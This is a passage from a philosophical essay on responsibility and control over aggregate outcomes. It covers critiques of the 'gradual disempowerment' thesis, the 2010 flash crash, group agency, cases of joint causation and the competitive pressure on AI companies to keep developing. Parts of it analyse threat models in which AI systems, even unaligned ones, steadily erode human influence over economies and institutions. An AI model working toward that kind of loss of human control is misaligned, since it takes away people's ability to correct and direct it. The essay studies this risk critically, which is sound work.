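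An economy in this position could look healthy for some time. Shops would still sell what people wanted, and elections would still take place. But these good results would be partly luck, like the tennis viewer's true belief about Federer, because the economy might not change if people wanted something else.

### Critics of this account

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control. It observes that an individual has almost no power against a society united against them, but that societies hardly ever unite in this way. AI systems in China and America also seem unlikely to collude, so it expects checks and balances to last.

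The question about the past is fair, because nothing in the ten-firm model is specific to AI. Fishing fleets have emptied shared waters in much the same way. The point about collusion is less convincing, because Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion. The ten firms each act alone and still ruin the pool. A balance of power between AI systems would protect people only if some of those systems were acting for them.

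A more detailed objection comes from the essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. It accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the AI systems, the land and the companies. Owners will receive the income, spend it on what they want, and so continue to shape the economy and culture. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. The essay adds that a few dozen people would run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful and loyal, these people would learn of any danger to their position and could agree to prevent it. The essay predicts that power will become concentrated among a few people, and considers it about ten times less likely that everyone will lose power even though AI systems do what people want.

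This is a strong reply to the claim that *all* humans would lose influence, but a much weaker one to anyone who wants outcomes to track the reasons of the affected public. Most people own little capital, and an economy that responded to a few thousand owners would fail that standard as badly as one that responded to nobody. Some critics also doubt that ownership would last. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Kulveit mocking the idea that shares in AI companies will always keep their value, and Oliver Habryka remarking that property rights have not historically survived changes of this size.

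The essay also asks whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since a well-aligned system might serve people better than they serve themselves. The tracking condition allows for such delegation, because it doesn't require humans to make the decisions themselves. But the system would still have to respond if people changed their minds, including about whether to keep relying on it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people who saw their influence shrinking would organise, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before it arrived. The future would then include reversals and sudden breaks rather than a smooth decline.

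An account of delegation should include opposition to it. The model assumes for simplicity that its ten owners never meet, vote or ask for a law, but it doesn't predict that real owners would behave this way. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it. Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends largely on timing, because a strike can work only while employers still need the strikers.

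*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models what happens when people and AI depend on each other less equally. People who control the AI can stay above the model's baseline until the AI is almost independent of them, even if it is not aligned with human interests at all. Everyone else needs the AI to be highly aligned much earlier. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since a small group might keep its position long after most people had lost theirs.

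The paper also questions whether laws and institutions will protect people whatever AI systems want. Institutions can protect a weaker party by making a stronger one lose heavily in a conflict, but those losses have to remain large compared with what the stronger party can produce. Laws also have to be enforced, and if an AI system enforces them, people's protection depends on whether that system cares about them.

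## Tracing when no one understands the whole

The owners of the twenty claims firms each know what their own software does and accept that insurers may complain about it. This meets the tracing condition for any one firm's system, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person who can understand a system's effects and recognize that they are answerable for those effects.

When the outcome is the number of assessors in the whole trade, the relevant system is all twenty firms and the job market they share. An economist could understand that system by comparing the number of trainees with the number of people about to retire, and could publish a forecast. But she didn't buy the software or stop the training, so nobody would hold her to account if her forecast came true. The owners caused the loss, and anyone may ask them to justify it, but from inside a single firm the only visible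 effect is a small saving on wages.

This is the split between the programmers who know a weapon's limits and the commanders who answer for its use, but it is harder to repair. An army can train its commanders to know those limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that designers must build a system so that its users can check whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Nobody designed the claims trade, so nobody has a duty to make that check possible. An owner who wanted to check would need figures that nineteen competitors have reason to keep private.

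### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A loss that takes thirty years is hard to study. A much faster example occurred in the US stock market in 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. Researchers have since examined the records almost order by order.

The collapse began in the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices had been falling all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the regulators' account of what followed, and a paper of the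 same name (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) adds some of the share prices.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, take some of the contracts. Other firms buy E-minis and sell the matching shares, which carries the pressure into the stock market. |
| 2:41 | Prices start to plunge across the market. The Dow Jones index loses about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. |
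| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for E-minis have shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading in them for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices soon start to recover. |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which cost $39.98 three minutes earlier, sell for one cent. By 2:50 they are back at $39.51. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its price before the fall. |

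Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers' orders. At one point Apple shares traded for almost $100,000 each.

### Five months of reconstruction

Five days after the crash of 6 May 2010, regulators still could not explain it. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, wrote in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* (2010) that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to Schapiro and Gensler (2010), who chaired the two bodies. The 104-page final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

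The regulators' staff concluded that the large sale set off the crash in a market already volatile and short of buyers, and that other trading programs then spread it. Chilton (2010) summed up the findings in *Crash Cart* by saying that "there was no one culprit".

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, contested the explanation (Fortune, 2016). In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Prosecutors alleged that his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in November 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, almost ten years after the crash, the Los Angeles Times still reported only that his trades "may have contributed"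 to it (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. He had placed them far from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders at that distance had almost no relationship to later price movements. They side with the regulators' original explanation. But they admit that they can't rule Sarao out, because some programs may have been tracking such imbalances, and outsiders cannot inspect the programs that were running that day. They also found that reports of some trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. The recovery began soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which late reports began to be labelled as late. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the delays had frightened traders away or were only a symptom of the rush of trading.

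In 2019, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen proposed a different mechanism in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Normally, traders who spot a price difference between two markets buy in the cheaper one and sell in the more expensive one, which brings the prices together. According to INSEAD Knowledge's account of the research, prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to fall. A seller in one market could then find buyers only in that market.

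### Who met the tracing condition?

The people at Waddell & Reed knew what their program did, but they could not have seen how little capacity the other side of the market had. In the published version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues calculate that the firms acting as go-betweens in the E-mini market never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, 8% of what the program was trying to sell. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the company said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

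The high-frequency traders were no better placed. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading during the crash with their trading over the previous three days and found that the pattern did not change when prices fell. An engineer who checked one of their programs at 2:44 would probably have seen it working as usual.

Sarao knew that he was deceiving people and that he could get into trouble for it, but the effect that matters for both requirements is the crash. Aldrich and colleagues argue that there was no way for him "or anyone else in the market" to foresee that his trading would have this result, even if the crash would not have happened without him.

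The regulators, who had a public duty to answer for the state of the markets, took months to work out what had happened in the crash. The researchers who have come closest to understanding it have no such duty, and some of them lost access to the data they needed to continue. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the CFTC shut off academic access after they published their first results.

The framework requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the possible effects. Researchers later explained much of the crash, but this does not show that anyone was in that position beforehand, because the researchers worked from a complete record of the day's orders, which did not exist until the day was over. If being able to explain a disaster from such a record were enough, almost any disaster would count as having been under somebody's control.

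It also defeats the condition's purpose of preventing harm. An explanation that arrives 147 days after a crash can't prevent that crash, but it can help prevent the next one, much as the investigation of one air accident makes later flights safer. INSEAD Knowledge mentions further flash crashes in 2013 and 2019. Tracing after the event therefore has some value for control if the same kind of event is likely to recur, people recover well enough to use what they learn, and somebody has the job of acting on it. The stock market recovered within the hour, but a trade that has lost its last assessor may not get another chance, and neither might a society that had lost its influence over its own institutions.

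### Pooling what several people know

If no single person understands the whole, perhaps several people can between them, depending on what each of them knows. Ten surveyors who have each measured one field can add up their figures to get the size of the farm. But a market's effects often come from interactions between its parts, which people who each know only one part have not measured.

A simplified model of the fund's program shows the difference. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. Each contract it sells then changes hands another k times, as fast traders pass it on to one another, and these trades count towards the volume too. If the program sells s contracts in a minute, total volume is 10,000 + (1 + k)s, so its sales settle at the level where

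s = 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + k)s), which gives s = 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + k)).

| Times each contract changes hands again (k) | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 9,000 |
| 11 | Sales never settle and end up growing by 8% a minute |

The model leaves out prices and does not show what k was on the day, though Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level. The fund's staff know the 9% but not k, while the fast traders have a rough idea of k but don't know that a program is selling in proportion to volume. Each rule is harmless alone, and only someone who knows both numbers can see the danger.

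Pooling would work here, because anyone with both figures could quickly see that the combination was unsafe. But the fund has a strong reason to keep its figure secret. If other traders knew it had 75,000 contracts to sell, they would sell first and leave it with a worse price. Competition therefore rewards people for withholding the knowledge that needs to be pooled.

Suppose the parties did agree to share their figures with someone they trusted. That person would understand the danger. If that person did not also accept that preventing it was their job, they would be another expert with no duty to act, like the economist. If they did accept it, one person would meet both requirements after all, and the market would have a supervisor.

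### Giving the job to an office

Many economies already have supervisors for particular markets. To see what such an office would have to do, it helps to use a framework that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum devised for autonomous weapons in 2021. They distinguish three layers of control. The technical layer contains the machine, the socio-technical layer contains the people who work with it, and the governance layer contains the institutions that supervise those people. Each layer needs some means of control before, during and after use, which makes nine places to look for gaps. Applied to the flash crash, the framework gives roughly this picture:

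| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The fund's staff set the program to 9% of volume | The program sells, and the exchange's software pauses one market | Computers keep a record of the orders |
| Socio-technical | Traders learn what their own programs do | Traders watch their own programs and can stop them | Firms explain their own trades |
| Governance | Regulators and exchanges write the rules | No office watches shares and futures together | Two regulators publish a joint report |

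Verdiesen and her colleagues also found a gap in the governance layer for autonomous weapons, where no independent institution supervises a weapon in use. The gap may be tolerable for a single weapon, because a commander in the layer below is still responsible for the whole attack. In a market, the people in the layer below each look after one program, so if no one supervises from the governance layer, no one is looking at the overall outcome.

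Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, build on this framework to separate control from oversight. They define control as action taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or as part of management and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to avoid them. An overseer who wants to prevent a failure therefore needs some means of control. Manheim and Homewood also argue that oversight is only meaningful if the overseer understands the system, including how its parts interact and how it responds to different kinds of change.

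Market supervisors have found this hard. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record of orders and trades in US shares and options. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020, and it left out futures, even though the sale that set off the flash crash was of futures.

But a supervisor doesn't have to foresee everything. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for carrying passengers safely. We expect the director to hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles, have them inspected, and step in when any of this stops working, but not to prevent a terrorist attack. The paper argues that it is fair to give someone responsibility for a future result if they know at least one workable way of achieving it and can monitor and adjust the process well enough to succeed under normal circumstances.

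By this standard, an office could meet the tracing condition for flash crashes without predicting any particular one. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that any of millions of actions might have set off the crash on 6 May. The official needs to know only that fast markets can collapse when buyers disappear, what the early signs are, and how to respond. The people who designed the exchange's five-second pause evidently knew something like this, and the pause worked even though no one knew why prices were falling.

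To track a slow outcome, a supervisor of the claims trade would have to decide years ahead that the number of trainees mattered, and keep counting them while every firm reported good results. Officials also change jobs, so the duty has to belong to the office, and each new holder has to learn what the last one knew. The tracing condition is met only while the current holder understands the trade and accepts the duty.

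### Making a group the controller

No official could read every figure about an economy, even with good data. The remaining possibility is that an organisation, rather than any one member of it, has the understanding and the accountability. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio already allow a company or a state to be a controller whose reasons a system tracks. But tracing, as defined, requires at least one *human* agent, so letting an organisation fill that role changes the condition.

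In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out when a group counts as an agent. It must have some picture of how things are, some goals for how they should be, and the ability to pursue those goals based on that picture. Even a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright meets this minimal standard. To be fit to be held responsible, a group must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge what is right or wrong in it, and have the control needed to choose.

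Combining the members' opinions is not enough to meet these requirements. For example, a three-member training board for the claims trade might agree to adopt a training rule if and only if AI is driving out trainees and a rule would solve the problem.

| Member | Is AI driving out trainees? | Would a rule solve it? | Adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
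| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a board that decided each question by majority vote would hold that there is a problem, that a rule would solve it, and that the board shouldn't adopt the rule. List and Pettit conclude that a group needs a procedure that keeps its views consistent over time. The board might vote only on the first two questions and let the answers settle the third. It would then adopt a rule that two of its three members oppose, which is why List and Pettit say that a group's view can be its own and not just a summary of its members' views.

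The philosopher Kendy Hess connected this idea with guidance control in 2014. Critics had objected that corporations cannot be responsible because their members or outside forces move them like puppets. Hess replied that a corporation can have its own commitments about facts and goals, and can act from its own mechanism that responds to reasons. For example, a claims firm's promise to settle every claim within ten days may outlast the managers who made it. Staff who dislike the policy still follow it, and the firm revises it when it costs too much. This meets most of the requirements for guidance control on Fischer and Ravizza's account.

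It is less obvious how a firm could take ownership of its mechanism, since this requires an agent to see itself as someone whom others may fairly hold to account. Perhaps a firm does so when it sets up a complaints department, publishes reasons for its decisions and changes its practice when it loses an argument. Such procedures could also solve the problem of the programmers and the commanders. An army that made programmers report a weapon's limits, and forbade commanders to use it until they had dealt with each report, would have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Critics can fairly reply that this works only because particular people read the reports and care what they contain, and that without such people the procedures may only store information.

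By Hess's argument, each of the twenty claims firms plausibly controls what it does. The argument doesn't extend to the trade, because the trade has no procedure for deciding anything. A market's prices do correct shortages, much as the robot sets its cylinders upright, but even if that counts as a procedure and makes the market a very simple agent, the market still isn't a controller. It can't consider whether a shortage of trainees is worse than high insurance premiums, and nobody can ask it for its reasons or show it that it was wrong. The same objection applies to treating humanity as a whole as the entity that sets the goals for AI.

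A state that governs the market is a much better candidate. It can gather figures from every firm, hold hearings, reach a decision and defend it in court or before the voters. But it can also fail in the same way as the programmers and commanders. In May 2010 one US agency was responsible for shares and another for futures, and the crash spread from one market to the other. A state meets the tracing condition for an outcome only if a body with the duty to act learns in time what the state's other parts know.

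A further worry is that a state might control the economy without its people controlling the state. Pettit addresses this in *On the People's Terms* (2012), where he analyses control as influence plus direction. A heckler who makes everyone lose their place influences a meeting, but he controls it only if his influence pushes it where he wants it to go. According to Pettit, the people control their government if they share equally in influence over it and that influence pushes policy in a direction they can all accept.

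Nobody has to plan this direction. In the short run, people vote, protest and take the government to court. Officials have to defend themselves with reasons that people on different sides could accept, and over decades some policies become impossible to defend. Pettit thinks this slow pressure lets the people direct the government as well as influence it.

On Pettit's account, consumers don't control the economy in the same way, even though their purchases also give it an unplanned direction by pushing firms to produce what they want. One difference is that influence in a market depends on how much money people have, so they don't share it equally. The other is that a firm that stops training newcomers has to satisfy its customers but doesn't have to justify itself to the would-be trainees, whereas a government that allowed the same loss would have to give them some explanation, at least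 at election time.

Pettit's account doesn't require ordinary voters to understand stock markets or the training of claims assessors. They can leave that to officials, provided they can tell when things are going badly and can replace those who failed to act. For an economy, tracing would lead to an office or a government that understands the outcome, and from there to a public that can change its course. Both steps have to work, and the public will struggle to do its part when a loss is invisible until it is too late to reverse.

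### Taking responsibility before one has control

Van de Poel and Sand argue that people can take responsibility for the future before they have the control that responsibility has so far seemed to require. They describe a resident who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She can't install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so it would be unfair to tell her that safe streets are her responsibility. But if the council does nothing, she can decide to make them her responsibility anyway. She might then put up warning signs, organise her neighbours or run for the council, acquiring control in order to honour her commitment.

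They think a commitment makes sense only under certain conditions. The resident must reasonably believe she knows, or could find out, at least one workable way to make the streets safer. There must also be things she could do to monitor and adjust the process that would affect the result, and she must reasonably believe she can gain guidance control over those actions. Someone who vowed to prevent all future flash crashes by writing letters to newspapers would not meet these conditions.

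This suggests a way out of the deadlock between the economist who sees the problem and the owners who cause it. The economist could treat the number of assessors as her concern, persuade the insurers to ask for training figures, and press for a training board. She already understands the problem and would be adding the sense of responsibility she lacked. An owner could first accept that the trade's future is partly their responsibility, then find out what the other nineteen firms are doing.

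According to van de Poel and Sand, taking responsibility is usually admirable but not required, though three considerations can make it a duty: how serious and urgent the problem is, whether someone is unusually able to deal with it, and how closely they are connected to it. Suppose one company supplies the AI systems to all twenty claims firms. It can see from its records that nobody is giving routine claims to trainees any more, which no individual owner can see, and its product helped cause this. The company therefore has a stronger reason than most to take responsibility for what happens to the trade.

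However, more control is not always welcome. Van de Poel and Sand point out that the resident who joins the council will have to deal with much more than traffic, and that technical attempts to control the climate could create new risks that nobody can control. A software supplier that began deciding how many people each customer must train would be taking a power nobody gave it. It could instead publish the figures and warn the regulator. Someone could then understand the loss in time to prevent it, but nobody would control the number of assessors until somebody with the power to change it acted on the warning.

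## Competition and outcomes that no one can prevent alone

If the software supplier published its figures, all twenty claims firms could see that their trade was running out of trained people, but none of them could stop it alone. Publishing the figures would not settle whether a firm is responsible for a result it could not have prevented, or who, if anyone, could have prevented it.

People often care more about results than about the acts behind them. *Responsibility for Consequences* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1998) gives the example of the Exxon Valdez tanker. The captain was presumably responsible for how he steered, but people mainly wanted to know whether he was responsible for the oil slick.

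### An assassin, a missile and some sharks

Like van Inwagen, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) distinguish in *The Inevitable* between a particular event and the general fact that such an event occurs, which would hold whatever had caused it. People who worry about aggregate outcomes usually have general facts in mind. For example, they care much more that a trade has lost its skills than about which firm's decision completed the loss.

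The "Assassin" case has the same structure as Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black. Sam murders the mayor for his own reasons, but if he had wavered, a device that his friend Jack had secretly put in Sam's brain would have made him do it. Sam could not have prevented the general fact that the mayor is shot, yet Fischer and Ravizza hold him responsible for it.

In "Missile", Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot stop it, but she deflects it towards a less crowded part of the city. She may well be responsible for which district it hits, but she is not responsible for its hitting Washington.

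In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) discusses "Shark", a case in which John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. John doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him on the way. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child.

Sam, Joan and John were all unable to prevent the result, so this inability cannot explain why only Sam is responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza's explanation has two parts:

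1. The process that leads to the act responds to reasons, as ordinary deliberation does.
2. The path from the act to the result is sensitive to the act. If the person had acted differently and the same kind of process had followed, the result would not have occurred.

Without a rule about back-up causes, Jack's device would excuse Sam, because the mayor would have been shot anyway. Fischer and Ravizza use the term "triggering event" for anything that would start a chain of causes leading to the result. When they apply the second part, they set aside every triggering event that does not actually occur, whether it is a human action or a natural event such as a lightning strike. Once the device is set aside, the mayor survives if Sam doesn't shoot. Elizabeth's launch did happen, so it cannot be set aside, and the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does.

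The sharks are harder to classify, because they never attack anyone either. The account yields Fischer's answer only if an attack on John would count as stopping him from interrupting a drowning already under way, and not as starting it. Fischer and Ravizza admit that the idea of starting a chain of causes has no sharp boundary.

Frankfurt suggested a variation without sharks. If John had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have overcome him. He never considers it, so the desire never arises. Fischer agrees with Frankfurt that John is responsible for failing to save the child in this case, because he would have succeeded if he had swum out. On this view, an obstacle that would have affected John's decision doesn't excuse the failure if it never operates, but an obstacle that would have kept his decision from saving the child does.

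Fischer and Ravizza add that people are not responsible for a result if they bring it about *solely* because they believe they cannot prevent it, a condition that matters a great deal for competitors.

### The same cases with firms

Fischer and Ravizza did not write about competition, so applying these cases to firms goes beyond their work. Suppose an insurer offers a contract to handle all the claims in a region with AI, which will put the local assessors out of work. A firm accepts because the contract pays well. If it had refused, a rival would have accepted on the same terms.

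Like Jack's device, this rival never acted, so we set it aside when judging the firm's responsibility. Without the rival, the assessors would have kept their jobs if the firm had refused. The firm is therefore responsible for their losing those jobs, and "somebody else would have done it" is no excuse. The firm still had no regulative control over the jobs, because it could not have saved them.

However, an owner might have wanted to keep the assessors and accepted the contract only because she was certain they would lose their jobs anyway. The extra condition excuses her. Few owners could honestly claim this, because the payment is usually at least part of their reason for accepting.

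Shareholders can also be in Jack's position. Suppose they would have replaced a chief executive as soon as she showed any sign of refusing the contract, but she never considered refusing. Their readiness to step in does not excuse her, because it had no effect on what she did.

Firms that act late are in a different position. If nine firms have already delegated and the trade can no longer be saved, the tenth is like Joan. Its choice may decide which town keeps an assessor for a few more years, but not whether the trade survives.

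An owner who could have protested but didn't is like John if nobody would have listened. She is not responsible for the loss, but others can still criticise her for not trying, especially if she kept quiet because she didn't care. If she had protested and failed, that criticism would be unfair.

Often the firms act at about the same time, so none can point to rivals who went before it. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a similar case, "Joint Assassins". Charlie and Betty, who know nothing of each other, shoot the president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been enough to kill him. If Betty's shot excused Charlie, his shot would also excuse her, and nobody would be even partly responsible for the president's death. Fischer and Ravizza find this plainly implausible and hold both shooters at least partly responsible.

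Their rule about back-up causes does not give this answer, because it sets aside only causes that never operate, and both bullets operated. They suggest that one may have to ignore, or "bracket", the other shot when assessing each assassin, but they leave the details open.

### Six firms out of ten

In the earlier model of ten firms, every delegation did some harm. Suppose instead that an industry keeps its trained staff as long as at least five of its ten firms go on training people. If six or more delegate the work to AI, the training system collapses and every firm loses $10 million a year. Delegating brings a firm $3 million a year, and all ten firms delegate.

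No firm could have prevented the loss alone, because the other nine would still have caused it. Any five firms could have prevented it by abstaining together, but no fewer could have.

Bracketing is harder here than in "Joint Assassins". A firm's choice decides the outcome only if one ignores exactly four of the other nine firms, so that five remain. If one ignores none of them, the loss happens whatever the firm does, and if one ignores all nine, the firm's delegation does no harm by itself. Fischer and Ravizza give no rule for choosing how many firms to ignore.

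Such cases are a known difficulty for theories that ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, as Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, observe. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for them in 2004. They count the smallest number of other choices, N, that would have to change before a person's choice became decisive, and set that person's degree of responsibility at

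1 ÷ (N + 1).

Four other firms would have to abstain before any one firm's choice became decisive, so each firm's share is 1/5. If only six had delegated, each firm's choice would have been decisive and its share would have been 1. The measure usefully shows how far a firm was from being able to change the outcome alone. It is less convincing as a measure of blame, because a firm's share falls when more rivals delegate.

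In *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control*, the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson (2010) looks instead at a group, imagining three people who each pour leftover solvent into a lake, unaware that the others are doing the same. The solvent from any two would have killed the fish, so none of the three made a difference. Björnsson reports that nearly everyone he asked still held them responsible for the dead fish.

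He then replaces two of the polluters with poisonous mud, which would have killed the fish on its own. Adam recklessly adds his solvent, and most people are now reluctant to hold him responsible for the dead fish. Adam's effect on the lake is the same as before, so people must be judging the three polluters together. Björnsson thinks people judge the cases differently because the three polluters' lack of care explains why the fish died, whereas Adam's lack of care does not explain the deaths in his lake. He later argued for a weaker requirement, that a person's poor motives need only be involved in a normal explanation of the outcome.

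On this view, the owners of the ten firms can be jointly responsible for the loss of staff if they ignored a risk they should have cared about. An owner who treats the other nine firms' choices as fixed overlooks that the people running those firms could have decided differently, and that they may be treating her choice as fixed too.

### From the ability to stop to control

Joint responsibility concerns what has already happened, so identifying who could still change an outcome requires another concept. This can be called *collective regulative control*, the power of several parties acting together to change an outcome that none of them can change alone.

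The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed group power in a similar way in 1972. According to the summary in *Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson, 2014), a group can determine an outcome at will if the outcome would happen when every member wanted it and would not happen when every member wanted the opposite. The ten firms meet this definition even if their owners have never spoken to one another.

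That seems too little for control. Björnsson describes a version of the lake in which three people each expect the fish to die whatever they do, but stop polluting to avoid doing wrong themselves. The fish survive. He fairly says that the three saved them, but none of them was trying to bring about that result, and if one had moved away and two newcomers had arrived, nobody would have adjusted. To control an outcome, a group also needs knowledge, trust, enforcement and a way to reverse course.

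The firms need to know that five of them must keep training, and how many already do. They also need a reason to trust one another. The table shows how a firm's yearly result, in millions of dollars, depends on what the others do.

| Other firms that delegate | This firm keeps training | This firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | +3 |
| 5 | 0 | −7 |
| 6 to 9 | −10 | −7 |

When all ten firms delegate, each loses 7. If only one firm goes back to training, it loses 10, and the second, third and fourth firms to do so also lose 10. The collapse ends only when a fifth firm joins them, so no firm wants to be among the first four unless it can count on a fifth.

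Once exactly five firms are training, though, the arrangement is stable, because any of the five that stopped would cause the collapse and drop from 0 to −7. The ten-firm model of steady harm had no stable arrangement like this. Still, every firm would prefer to be one of the five that delegate, which earn 3 each while the others earn nothing. They could resolve this by sharing the gains. If each delegator paid 1.5 to a different firm that trains, all ten would be 1.5 better off than if nobody had delegated.

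An arrangement with no spare firm is dangerous because one bankruptcy would ruin it. With only five firms training, enforcement is unnecessary because each firm knows the arrangement would fail if it left. If six firms train, the arrangement would survive any one of them leaving, so each could gain $3 million by dropping out. Two might leave at once, each assuming the others would stay. A safety margin therefore needs enforcement, such as a fine of more than $3 million for dropping out.

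The firms have more control if they can revise their decision than if they can only lock it in, because they may have chosen badly. They may find that the industry needs seven training firms, or that it needs none because the AI turned out to be excellent.

Antitrust law may also prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Six days later, four subscribers to their chatbots sued in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that antitrust law forbids the companies from agreeing to slow down, because customers would get less for their money. The subscribers do not object to a company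 deciding on its own to slow down for safety.

If the subscribers are right, companies may lawfully act only on their own, which cannot work, while the joint action that might work is illegal. The law has a sound reason to forbid it, since companies that can jointly limit the pace of development can usually also limit competition over price. A government can resolve the conflict by allowing or supervising a particular agreement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had foreseen the legal problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between companies or at least made them possible.

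### Pressure as an excuse

AI companies say openly that competition stops them from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing all of them together. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

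Such pressure rarely takes away a firm's control over its own decisions. An owner who delegates because refusing would cost her $3 million has guidance control of that decision, as the owners of the claims firms do. She also has regulative control of it, because she could refuse and accept the cost.

Leading AI companies have shown that they can bear a pause or an expensive precaution alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a security breach had forced his company to pause its own training. OpenAI also put the compute cost of its new safety monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The article adds that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. Neither company stopped development,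 and these examples don't show that a leading company could withstand falling a year behind.

If resisting competitive pressure would do a firm enough harm, few people would blame it for giving in. An owner who would otherwise lose the business and put three hundred people out of work has a much better excuse than one who would miss a bonus. The law makes a similar allowance for people who act under serious threats. Such pressure affects how much blame the owner deserves, but she may still have been in control of what she did.

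Severe competition can also take away a group's power to change an outcome while leaving each owner free to decide. Suppose the number of people a firm can train depends on its size, and that firms which keep training lose a tenth of their customers each year to those that don't. Five such firms that start with half the market will have less than a quarter of it after seven years. Even if their owners never choose to stop training, the trade will lose its skills, because these firms will have shrunk and can train fewer people.

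Abstaining alone may also make things worse. In one of Björnsson's variations on the lake, each polluter knows that the others will refuse to stop and that a small drop in pollution would only kill the fish sooner. Björnsson thinks that none of them then has a reason to stop, though together they still have an obligation to save the fish. Amodei made a similar point about countries. In remarks quoted by Berkowitz, he said that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies are ahead of companies in authoritarian states, above all China. If democracies slowed down more than that, he argued, the authoritarian states would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

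The argument depends on knowing that the others will refuse. For rivals within the United States, that became harder to claim after 12 September, when Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei. Public agreement is still far from a commitment, and Berkowitz notes that the companies had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" means. Three days later, Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But if a company says it would stop if its rivals did, we can reasonably expect it to help find out whether they would. Competitive pressure is a much better excuse for failing to change the outcome alone than for never trying to organise the others.

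### Powers that already exist

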